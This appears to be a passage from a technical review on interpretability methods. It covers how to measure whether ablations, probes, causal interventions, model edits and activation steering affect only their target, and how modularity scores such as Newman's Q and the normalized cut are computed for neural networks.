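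Ablating any one of the other 25 heads has almost no effect, yet the loss is 34 percentage points larger when they are all ablated along with the induction heads. Wang interprets this as redundancy. The 25 heads could be backups for the induction heads, like head B, or they could supply the induction heads with information in several interchangeable ways. Ablating the 25 heads together while leaving the induction heads in place would help to separate these explanations. Copying would stay intact if the 25 heads were only backups, but much of it would be lost if the induction heads relied on them for information.

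## Measuring whether an intervention affects only its target

Ablating 30 heads together destroyed 94.7% of GPT-2 small's ability to copy from context, but the model may have lost other abilities too. To find out, an evaluator has to test the model on other tasks under the same ablation and, ideally, ablate the circuits for those tasks as well. The results form a table with a row for each intervention and a column for each task. The numbers here are invented and show the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

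| Circuit ablated | Name task | Addition | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name circuit | 60 | 5 | 8 |
| Addition circuit | 4 | 70 | 6 |
| Spelling circuit | 7 | 3 | 50 |

Each circuit's effect on its own task is on the diagonal. If the circuits are specific, the diagonal entries are large and the others are small, as they are here.

Comparing entries along a row shows how one ablation affects different tasks, and comparing entries down a column shows how different ablations affect one task. Row comparisons are misleading if some tasks break more easily than others, and column comparisons are misleading if some circuits are larger than others. Small samples are also a problem, as Huang's larger rerun of the copying experiment showed.

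### Single and double dissociation

These comparisons come from the study of brain damage. If a patient with damage in one area can no longer speak fluently but still understands speech, neuropsychologists call this a single dissociation. If another patient, with damage elsewhere, speaks fluently but doesn't understand speech, the two cases together form a double dissociation. In the table above, the name circuit and the addition circuit form a double dissociation because ablating either one ruins performance on its own task and barely affects performance on the other task.

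A single dissociation may mean only that one task is harder. For example, a model might favor the right answer by 5 logits on every prompt of an easy task and by 1 logit on every prompt of a hard one.

| Ablation | Logits lost, easy task | Logits lost, hard task | Accuracy, easy task | Accuracy, hard task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| General damage | 2 | 2 | 100% | 0% |
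| Damage to the easy task's circuit | 6 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

The general damage harms both tasks equally, but it looks specific to the hard task when measured by accuracy. Equal damage of any size could not produce the last row, because it would break the hard task before the easy one. Finding both patterns is therefore much better evidence of specificity than finding one. Logit differences would reveal the equal damage in this example, but the same disruption can also reduce the logit difference more on one task than on another.

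Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that a network has separate modules. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries et al., 2026) cites a 1993 simulation by Plaut and Shallice in which graded damage produced a double dissociation in a network without separate modules.

Their own experiment measured the kind of damage separately from the amount. They zeroed parts of the attention and MLP weights in five models with about a billion parameters each. Another language model then checked the outputs for 21 symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of responses after MLP damage and 56.8% after attention damage. MLP damage led more often to vague or off-topic text, while attention damage did relatively more harm to fluency. This difference remained when they compared lesions that caused similar numbers of symptoms,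 but it was small. Across all the symptoms, the two average profiles differed by only 3.7 percentage points, so damage to either part mostly causes the same problems.

In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) disabled the units they had linked to two types of aphasia and found more aphasia-like decline than after random lesions of the same size. Their primary outcome combines tests of speech, comprehension, repetition and naming into one severity score from 0 to 100. A fall in that score doesn't show which abilities declined, so evidence for a dissociation between them has to come from the separate tests.

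### Control tasks for probes

A probe needs its own specificity test because it can succeed by memorizing the task instead of reading the answer from the activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a test that researchers still use. The paper's main example was a probe that predicts parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model.

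1. Give every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 real ones. "Dog" might become an adverb wherever it occurs.
2. Train a new probe of the same design to predict these random tags.
3. Subtract its accuracy from the original probe's accuracy.

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo because the network could learn random tags almost as well. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points.

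Layers can also rank differently on selectivity than on accuracy. The linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps a probe on both the linguistic task and the control task.

This is also a weakness of the test, because the control score depends on the model's activations as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case where the test went wrong. A prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones, so it looked like the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other tests had pointed to the opposite conclusion. Each word always gets the same random tag, and the model's activations contain the word's identity, so a probe can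 do well on the control task by reading the activations.

Current studies design controls around the shortcuts a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a given hidden state will succeed. Early states in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only the position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Jiang shuffled labels between whole sequences, and the control probes did no better than a guess based on position. The probes trained on real labels did read something from the activations, but a selective probe doesn't show that the model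 uses what the probe reads.

### Completeness and selectivity of an intervention

In causal probing, researchers use a probe to change a property inside the model and then observe the output. Selectivity has a different meaning here. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) defines it as how well an intervention preserves other properties, and defines completeness as how fully the intervention changes the intended property.

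They worked with BERT, a 2018 language model, on sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where the model must choose between "locks" and "lock". The intended property is the number of the subject, "boy". The property to preserve is the number of the nearer noun, "keys". Separate validation probes, which play no part in the intervention, read both properties before and after it. For an intervention that switches the subject from singular to plural:

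completeness = 1 − distance between the probe's prediction afterwards and certainty that the subject is plural

selectivity = 1 − (distance between the other probe's predictions before and after) / (largest possible distance)

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Suppose the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 for the subject after the intervention. The distance from certainty is 0.1, so completeness is 0.9. If the other probe's probability that "keys" is plural falls from 1 to 0.3, the distance is 0.7 and selectivity is 0.3. Reliability is then (2 × 0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 + 0.3), or 0.45.

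Reliability is the harmonic mean of the other two scores, so it is low if either of them is low. An intervention that does nothing therefore has low reliability, even though its selectivity is perfect.

| Intervention | Completeness | Selectivity | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Very weak | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Strong but careless | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
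| Moderate | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Canby and colleagues compared six methods in BERT's last layer, each at the strength that maximized its reliability. The table leaves out two of the three gradient-based methods, which scored about the same as the one shown.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Moves the activation to the other side of a linear probe's boundary | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
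| FGSM | Follows the gradient of a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Deletes the directions that linear probes use | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Deletes a small subspace found by optimization | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep and INLP use the same linear probes, so the gap between their scores comes from AlterRep switching the property where INLP deletes it. The scores may be too low for the deletion methods, because every subject in an English sentence is singular or plural, so the validation probes had no examples of what deletion should produce. AlterRep also leads only in the last three layers. In the first nine, all the gradient-based methods were more reliable.

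The selectivity scores cover only one non-target property, which the validation probe predicted with 88.4% accuracy. An intervention could therefore ruin BERT's representation of tense, for example, and still have a selectivity score of 1.

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) later used the same scores on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*. They push the hidden state in whichever direction raises the logit of one verb form over the other, without using a probe during the intervention, and report higher reliability than earlier methods on both models. Such an intervention would change the verb whether or not it changed the model's representation of the subject, so the output alone can't confirm completeness.

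### Changing one fact about a city

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures side effects in the model's answers, so it does not rely on validation probes. The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with at least four attributes. A researcher might claim, for example, that a feature of the activation at "Paris" encodes the city's continent.

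1. Run "Tokyo is a large city" and save the feature's value.
2. Run "Paris is in the continent of" with that value in place of the original. The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia".
3. Run "People in Paris speak" with the same replacement. The answer should still be "French".

The cause score is the share of prompts about the intended attribute on which the answer changes to the second city's value. The isolation score is the share of prompts about another attribute on which the answer stays the same, averaged over the other attributes. The overall score is their ordinary average:

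disentangle = (cause + isolation) / 2

In Llama2-7B, distributed alignment search scored 56.5% on entities it hadn't seen in training. A version also trained to leave the other attributes unchanged scored 60.1%, sparse autoencoder features scored 48.6%, and replacing the whole activation scored 40.5%.

An intervention that did nothing would have a cause score near zero and an isolation score near 100%, provided the model answers the original prompts correctly. Its overall score, the average of the two, would be about 50%, which is higher than the sparse autoencoder's. Their harmonic mean would be near zero. The relevant baseline for the ordinary average is therefore 50%, which the best method beat by about 10 points.

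Some of the failures may come from links between the attributes rather than flaws in the methods. A city's country determines its continent, so a patch that moves Paris to Japan should also move it to Asia, but the isolation score counts the change of continent as an error. All five supervised methods had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude. Since the methods had different training objectives, Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model ties these attributes together.

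Averaging can also hide serious damage. Each city in the benchmark has six attributes. If patching the country always changes the language but never the other four, isolation is still 80%.

### Neighborhood tests for edited facts

Model editing changes a fact by changing the model's weights, often in the MLP layers where interpretability researchers believe the fact is stored. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced an editing method called ROME and a set of 21,919 false facts for testing edits. If an edit places the Louvre in Rome, the model is then tested on neighborhood prompts about other things in Paris, such as the Eiffel Tower. The neighborhood score is the share of these prompts on which the edited model still gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Rome". The overall score is the harmonic mean of the neighborhood score, the edit's success rate on the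 original prompt, and its success rate on paraphrased prompts.

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, found that the test missed a common problem. After an edit about the Louvre, merely mentioning the museum could make the model complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They therefore put the edited fact in front of every neighborhood prompt. These are the neighborhood scores for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters:

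| Model | Original prompts | Prompts that begin with the edited fact |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning of one layer, with a limit on the change | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| MEMIT, which spreads the edit over several layers | 0.82 | 0.40 |

MEMIT has the fewest side effects on the original prompts, but fine-tuning has the fewest on the harder ones. The added sentence also lowers the unedited model's score, so the fair comparison is with that model, shown in the first row. Relative to it, MEMIT's score drops by 0.01 on the original prompts and 0.23 on the harder ones, while fine-tuning's drops by 0.04 and only 0.09.

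The neighborhood score compares only two answers, so Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues added the KL divergence between the unedited and edited models' predictions, which also detects a rise in the probability of related words such as "Vatican". On GPT-J, this divergence was about 11 times as high on the harder prompts for MEMIT, 5 times for ROME and 1.6 times for fine-tuning. But fine-tuning's edits held up less well under paraphrase than the other methods' edits, so its advantage may partly come from weaker edits. The unedited model has the best neighborhood scores of all, even though it hasn't learned the new fact.

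### Side effects of steering

Steering adds a direction to a model's residual stream while it runs, for example to make the model more concise or more willing to refuse. The usual tests for side effects are narrow. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports that AxBench, one of the larger benchmarks, tests 500 steering targets but checks for side effects only on instruction following and fluency. *SteeringSafety* (2025) looks for interference only between safety-related behaviors.

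Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, filled in a much larger table, with 67 behaviors as columns and the 47 to 52 behaviors they could reliably steer as rows. They tested Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

1. For each steered behavior, find the widest range of strengths at which the model still writes normal text.
2. Generate four responses at each of five strengths, for 96 prompts of six kinds.
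3. Have another language model score every response on all 67 behaviors, from 1 to 4.
4. For each prompt, fit a straight line to the scores as the strength increases. Average the slopes and multiply by the width of the range.

If a score rises by 0.05 per unit of strength and the range is 4 units wide, the side effect is 0.2 points.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs had a statistically significant side effect, or 22 to 33 for each steered behavior. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, which is modest on a four-point scale, though the largest effects on Gemma-3-4B exceeded one point. Steering that model to take more initiative changed 36 other behaviors, while steering its detection of harmful intent changed 9.

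Some of these links are almost true by definition, since a more concise answer has to explain less. A trade-off between elaborate and terse answers accounted for about 64% of the variation in the table, but without steering, the main pattern in the models' scores accounted for only 8.6% to 10.0%. Definitions alone should produce a similar pattern with or without steering, so steering seems to add much of the connection.

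The table is also asymmetric. Steering Gemma-3-4B to be more thorough made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it to admit uncertainty made it less thorough. When both effects in a pair were significant, they had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. Cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two steering directions, is a popular way to predict side effects, but it cannot capture this asymmetry because it is the same whichever direction a researcher steers with. It explained at most 19% of the variation. Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how a direction changes as it passes through later layers. They correctly predicted whether a behavior would rise or fall in 68% to 78% of the cases they flagged as major.

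Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, so these side effects don't come from just any disturbance. But a random direction is a weak control for a claim about specificity, as *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) shows. The study steered with function vectors, directions that make a model carry out a particular task, and compared each with other directions of equal length. In Llama, the right vector had a normalized effect of 0.824 and the comparison directions had at most 0.085. In Qwen, the right vector's effect of 0.544 would have looked specific next to a random direction's 0.175, but three structured comparison directions had effects of 0.612 to 0.665.

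### Six tasks and five models

The same kind of table can test whether circuits are specific. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits for two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the name task, a question about the colors of objects, and easy and hard school science questions. It used Gemma 2 2B, Llama-3.2-3B, an instruction-tuned version of each, and Qwen3-4B.

They scored every component on 1,000 prompts per task and kept the top 10% for each prompt. A task's circuit consists of the components kept on at least half of the prompts. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the components and once with individual MLP neurons. They used two scoring methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP changes the backward pass so that its estimates come closer to the effects of real patching.

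They then set each circuit's activations to zero and measured the loss of accuracy on 200 new prompts from every task. If drop(A, B) is the loss on task A from ablating task B's circuit, then

specificity gap of A = drop(A, A) − average of drop(A, B) over the other five tasks B

This compares ablations on the same task, so a task's general sensitivity to ablation can't create a gap by itself. A gap of zero means that ablating the task's own circuit reduces performance no more than ablating the other tasks' circuits does.

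| Model | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.4 | 13.1 | 26.0 | 17.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 1.1 | 13.7 | 31.4 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.6 | 0.1 | 19.9 | 17.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | 0.2 | 1.1 | 26.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.7 | −1.0 | 43.5 | 36.7 |
| Average | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

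The gaps are in percentage points. The circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were hardly specific, although those from EAP-IG did much more damage than random sets with the same number of each type of component. RelP's average of 5.4 comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models. Mean ablation gave similar results, with average gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for heads and MLP blocks, and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

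Much of the result for EAP-IG comes from the MLP blocks. On addition, the circuit for a prompt contained an average of 23.7 of the 26 MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B, all 28 in Llama-3.2-3B and 35.1 of the 36 in Qwen3-4B. Zeroing nearly every MLP block would probably ruin performance on any task. The small gaps are therefore good evidence that these particular circuits are not specific, but weak evidence about whether their attention heads are specific.

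Neuron circuits have the opposite weakness. Li and Subramani measured consistency within a task by the share of each prompt's own circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit:

reuse = average over prompts of (components in both circuits) / (components in the prompt's circuit)

The median was 88.6% for heads and blocks with EAP-IG and 78.4% with RelP. For neurons, it was 3.9% with EAP-IG and 4.5% with RelP. For example, a neuron circuit can therefore be specific to addition but leave out almost all of the neurons the method selected for any one addition problem.

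In the name task, for example, ablating the neuron circuit had no effect on accuracy. Li and Subramani studied this further in Gemma 2 2B using sparse autoencoder features, which behaved much like neurons. Ablating the 256 features that most prompts shared left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own top features lowered the correct name's log-probability by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt.

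Addition is an exception among the circuits of heads and blocks. The team split the circuits for each pair of tasks into shared components and components that belong to only one task, this time counting only components selected on every prompt. For the other five tasks, ablating the shared components reduced accuracy the most. For addition, ablating the components unique to addition removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. The method can therefore find a fairly specific set of large components when one exists.

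Li and Subramani also give a reason not to treat the overlap as a failure. Models may learn general operations, such as retrieving an item from the prompt, and use them in many tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads attended mostly to the beginning-of-text token, and the other two attended to the relevant words in every task.

This is plausible for the two heads, but an MLP block contains thousands of neurons, and two tasks could use different neurons in the same block without sharing any computation. Except for the two sets of science questions, the neuron circuits of different tasks hardly overlapped, which supports this second explanation. This evidence isn't conclusive, because those circuits include only a small part of what the method selected on each prompt.

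### Moving an activation to another prompt

A component can be necessary for one kind of task without representing the operation that the task requires. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested this with attention heads in three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using tasks on arithmetic, comparisons, digit properties, dates and clock times.

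Quirke first chose heads by how selectively ablating them harmed the target task. The score is the loss of log-probability on the target task minus the largest loss on any other task. For clock times in Qwen2.5-7B, ablating five heads reduced log-probability by 1.875 nats on the target task and by at most 0.486 on any other, a difference of 1.389. Because the score uses the largest loss instead of the average, small losses on some non-target tasks can't offset a large loss on another.

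Quirke also tested the leading head for clock times, the first head in the first layer, by ablating it and then restoring its normal output while the model read the prompt. This reversed 82% of the damage from the ablation, so the head matters to the task, and most of its effect comes before the answer begins. Its output might determine whether later layers add or subtract. If so, copying its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add.

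Suppose the prompt asks for the time two hours before 5:00, and the patched activation comes from a prompt that asks for the time two hours after 5:00. If "7:00" becomes more likely, the patch may have transferred the operation, the answer, or something more general about the prompt, and Quirke's controls separate these possibilities.

| Source of the activation | What a similar effect would mean |
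|---|---|
| A prompt with the same answer but a different operation | The patch carries the answer |
| A prompt with the same operation as the target but different wording | The patch carries general context |
| The target prompt itself | The patching code disturbs the model |

In Qwen, copying the head's activation from an addition prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209 nats. A control activation, from a prompt with the same operation as the target, raised it even more, by 1.338 nats. The patch therefore transferred general context, and there is no evidence that it transferred addition.

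None of the other heads Quirke tested passed either, though only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task had the full set of controls. The result was the same under harder conditions. In Qwen, one direction clearly distinguished addition from subtraction inside a longer calculation, but intervening on it never made the model give the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way. With 32 failures, the true success rate each way could still be as high as 10.9%.

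A failed transfer is informative only if the test can detect a successful one. Quirke tested this with a known function vector, which raised Qwen's success on a comparison task from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open. The vector never overrode a prompt with explicit instructions to do something else, which the head experiments required. In a small transformer that Quirke trained on addition and subtraction, a patch did override the prompt, but only one of three training runs produced a compact signal to patch. The negative results are therefore evidence against simple, portable signals in the heads tested, but the operation could still depend on several components together.

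### Choosing the other tasks

Every score in this section depends on which other tasks the evaluator includes. Suppose an ablation lowers a model's score by 50 points on two of ten other tasks and doesn't affect the remaining eight. The average side effect is 10 points. Adding ten more tasks that the ablation doesn't affect lowers the average to 5, although the model is just as damaged as before. The largest side effect is 50 points either way, so an evaluator should report it along with the average. However, the largest value is more sensitive to noise and tends to rise as the list of tasks gets longer.

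Closely related tasks, by contrast, lower the score. Suppose that ablating the circuit for easy science questions lowers performance on them by 60 points, ablating the circuit for hard science questions lowers it by the same amount, and ablating each of the remaining four circuits lowers it by 10. The average drop from ablating the five other circuits is 20 points, so the specificity gap is 40. Excluding the circuit for hard science questions would raise the gap to 50. That circuit belongs in the comparison if the claim is about a circuit for *easy* science questions, but not if it is about a circuit for science questions in general, which should affect both.

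The most informative tasks are those that should suffer if a rival explanation is true. For a head that supposedly does arithmetic, these include tasks with the same answer format but no arithmetic. Quirke's leading arithmetic head in Qwen passed the selectivity test against the other task families, but in further tests, ablating it also disrupted exact answers outside arithmetic. The head seems to help the model produce the answer rather than calculate it.

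Researchers also have to compare methods' side effects at the same level of intended effect. Suppose method A achieves 90% of the intended change and lowers scores on other tasks by 20 points, while method B achieves 30% and lowers them by 5. If a researcher strengthened method B until it also achieved 90%, it might lower those scores by 40 points, twice as much as method A. Plotting side effects against the intended effect at several strengths, starting from no intervention, shows which method does less damage for the same result.

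## Measuring how modular a model's circuits are

When an intervention damages several functions at once, the researcher may have picked the wrong components, or the network may not separate those functions. Modularity scores address the second possibility. Structural modularity is the extent to which a network's components form densely connected groups with few connections between them, while functional modularity is the extent to which separate groups of components serve separate functions.

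Groups of neurons can be largely disconnected from each other and still perform the same function. For example, two groups with hardly any connections between them could both be adding numbers. Neurons with different functions can also sit within a single densely connected group, which could contain some neurons for adding and others for spelling.

### Scoring the groups in a graph

Structural scores treat a network as a graph, a set of nodes with weighted edges between them. For example, six nodes can form two triangles joined by one edge. If every edge has weight 1, the total edge weight m is 7. A node's degree is the total weight of its edges, so the degrees in each triangle sum to 2 + 2 + 3 = 7.

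Newman's Q, named after the physicist Mark Newman, compares the weight inside the groups with the weight that random connections would put there if every node kept its degree:

Q = sum over groups of [weight inside the group / m − (sum of the group's degrees / 2m)²]

If each triangle is a group, each contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or 0.179, to Q, for a total of 0.36. The highest possible Q for g groups of equal size is 1 − 1/g, which is 0.5 for two groups and 0.9 for ten. A Q of 0.45 is therefore close to the maximum for two groups but only half the maximum for ten.

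The normalized cut, or n-cut, measures the weight that leaves each group:

n-cut = sum over groups of (weight leaving the group / sum of the group's degrees)

The n-cut for the triangles is 1/7 + 1/7, or 0.29, and a lower value means a more modular graph. Some authors halve the sum. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the chance that you leave a group if you pick one at random and follow one of its edges, chosen in proportion to weight. For the triangles, that chance is 0.29 / 2, or 14%.

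Putting every node in one group gives an n-cut of zero, the lowest possible, so the researcher has to fix the number of groups in advance. Algorithms that maximize Q determine the number of groups as part of the search. Finding the best division exactly takes too long for a large graph, so algorithms that minimize n-cut and those that maximize Q both approximate it.

### Turning a network into a graph

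*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) represents a network as a graph in which each neuron is a node and the strength of each edge is the absolute value of the weight between two neurons. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters over an image, the nodes are channels and the strength of each edge is the sum of the absolute values in one filter. Researchers can compute the score without running the network. But the graph treats a connection that excites a neuron like one that inhibits it, and it fully counts connections that real inputs never use.

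The same function can also have very different graphs. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change what the network computes. Suppose four neurons form a chain with weights of 1, 1 and 1, with the first two neurons in one group and the last two in another. Rescaling the two middle neurons can change the weights to 10, 0.01 and 10.

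| Weights along the chain | Q | n-cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 10, 0.01, 10 | 0.50 | 0.001 |

The second network looks almost perfectly modular but computes exactly the same function as the first. Training a network to have a low n-cut could therefore improve the score by rescaling alone. To prevent this in their own training, Filan and colleagues rescaled every hidden neuron after each step so that its incoming weights kept a fixed overall size.

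Q can also be misleading for layered networks. Its null model, the random network it uses as a baseline, allows an edge between any two nodes, but neurons in an ordinary layered network connect only to the next layer. Suppose a network has four equally wide layers, and every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer with the same weight. This network has no structure beyond its layers, yet splitting it between the second and third gives a Q of 0.17, the same as for the chain. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) found that a standard algorithm for maximizing Q produced groups that covered too few layers in layered networks, partly because each input feeds so many neurons.

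The choice of edges is even less obvious for a transformer, because the residual stream links every component to all later ones. Wang's map of GPT-2 small based its edges on the alignment between what one head writes and what a later head reads. That is a reasonable choice, but a modularity score computed from the map then depends on how the edges were defined as much as on the model.

### Trained networks against shuffled ones

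Because of these problems, a Q or n-cut value means little without a suitable baseline. The first large comparisons used small image classifiers. Filan and colleagues compared each trained network with an untrained one and with copies whose weights they had randomly shuffled within each layer. Shuffling keeps each layer's weight values, so any difference between the trained network and its shuffled copies has to come from how training arranged those values.

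The table shows the average share of a group's weight that leaves the group, calculated from the n-cuts for 12 groups. The first three rows are fully connected networks that classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. Pruning here removes the smallest 90% of weights, and an L1 penalty pushes weights towards zero during training.

| Network | Trained | Shuffled | Runs more modular than their shuffles |
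|---|---|---|---|
| No extras | 84% | 85% | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout and pruning | 70% | 77% | 5 of 5 |
| L1 penalty and pruning | 84% | 23% | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional network, pruned | 87% | 84% | 0 of 5 |
| VGG-16, a large photo classifier | 65% | 68% | 1 of 1 |

A run counts in the last column if its n-cut was lower than those of all 50 of its shuffles, or of at least 99 of 100 for VGG-16. Untrained digit networks scored 85% to 87%. All five runs of the plain digit network had a lower n-cut than every shuffle, by about one percentage point, so the result is statistically clear but very small. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of this work, describes its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

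The 23% in the third row probably comes from small groups of neurons that are almost disconnected from the rest of the network. Filan and colleagues saw such groups in some networks trained with a related penalty, and retrained those networks until the score looked normal.

The number of groups can change the result. With 4 groups, 37 of 40 pruned networks had a lower n-cut than all 320 of their shuffles, but with 2 groups, none did. This may be because the two-way split with the lowest n-cut separates early layers from late ones. Shuffling within layers doesn't change the total weight between one layer and the next, so it doesn't change the n-cut of that split, and the test can't detect a difference.

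Some evidence links the modular structure to learning. Networks trained on random images that they failed to learn were no more modular than their shuffles, while networks that memorized a smaller set of random images were (10 of 10 runs without dropout). Filan and colleagues also trained networks on pairs of digits side by side. When the label was the last digit of their sum, which required recognizing both digits, pruned networks scored 71% against 77% for their shuffles. When both images showed the same digit, the gap was only about one point. This fits the idea that separate parts of the network process separate images. But networks trained on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines scored between those trained on either alone, whereas separate processing should have made them more modular than both.

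### Grouping units by what they do

Researchers can also define the edges by the units' behavior instead of their weights. Watanabe (2018), in *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*, grouped units by how they correlate with the network's inputs and outputs. The method produces a tree of nested groups because nobody knows the right number of groups in advance.

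Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, asked whether it matters how similarity between neurons is defined. Two neurons can be similar because they respond to the same inputs, or because changing them has similar effects on the output. For example, two neurons that both respond to a loop at the top of a digit are similar in the first sense, but not in the second if one raises the score for 9 and the other lowers the score for 1.

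The team trained 270 small networks on MNIST, kept the 249 that worked, and built graphs from eight measures of similarity between neurons, four based on activity and four on influence. They then searched for the groups of neurons that maximized Q. Measures of the same kind usually produced similar groups, but there was little agreement between groups based on activity and groups based on influence. Anyone claiming that a network "has a module" for something therefore needs to specify which kind of measure defines it. Influence is more relevant to claims about causes.

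Dropout raised Q more than any other setting, although they had expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons. Q rose because neurons became near-copies of each other. For example, four neurons that form two pairs of exact copies, with no similarity between the pairs, have a Q of 0.5, the maximum for two groups. Yet the network computes only two things, each twice. Ablating one copy can also have little effect because the other remains.

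Lange and colleagues also doubt the null model. Q's baseline describes random connections, and it isn't obvious that it also predicts how similar two unrelated neurons should be.

### Lesioning the groups

Removing a group of neurons is a causal test of whether it has its own function. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) divided the neurons of image classifiers into groups, using either the weights or correlations between activations. They removed the part of each group that lay in one layer and compared the damage with that from removing each of 19 random sets of the same size from the same layer.

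They summarized the comparisons in two ways. The first ranks each group by damage among its random sets, so that a percentile p near 0 means unusually high damage, and averages −ln p over the groups. This average is about 0.98 if the groups are no different from random ones. It is very sensitive to a few extreme groups. For example, two groups at percentiles of 0.025 and 0.975 give 1.86, while two groups at 0.5 give 0.69. The second summary compares the amounts of damage directly, and values above 1 mean that the groups did more damage than random sets on average.

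The two summaries can disagree. In a classifier of small photographs, groups of neurons based on the weights scored 1.50 on the first summary and 0.68 on the second. Some of the groups were unusually important, but the typical group mattered less than a random set of neurons. Hod and colleagues count this as a success because they want to find groups worth studying, but it would only weakly support a claim that the network as a whole is modular.

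A group can be important without being specialized, because every function may rely on it. The team therefore measured how unevenly removing a group affected different image classes. In VGG-16, removing a group did more damage than removing a random set (1.21 on the second summary), but the gap between the worst-affected and least-affected classes was smaller (0.79). The groups were not specific to classes, but they did seem to share visual features, since a single artificial image could often excite a whole group more strongly than a random set. The groups may have a specific function that the class labels don't capture, but the lesions alone don't show what it is.

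### Finding the weights that each task needs

Researchers who start from the tasks don't have to guess the groups. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) searched for the weights a trained network needs for one task.

1. Freeze the network's weights.
2. Give every weight a probability of being kept, at first 0.9.
3. Train these probabilities on the task, with a penalty that pushes them down unless the task needs the weight.
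4. Keep the weights whose probability ends above 0.5 and set the rest to zero.

The weights that remain form the task's mask. Inverting the mask, which removes exactly those weights, tests whether other tasks can do without them.

The team first trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the answer. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs. The masks for the two operations shared many weights near the inputs and outputs and fewer in between, so the networks specialized to some degree.

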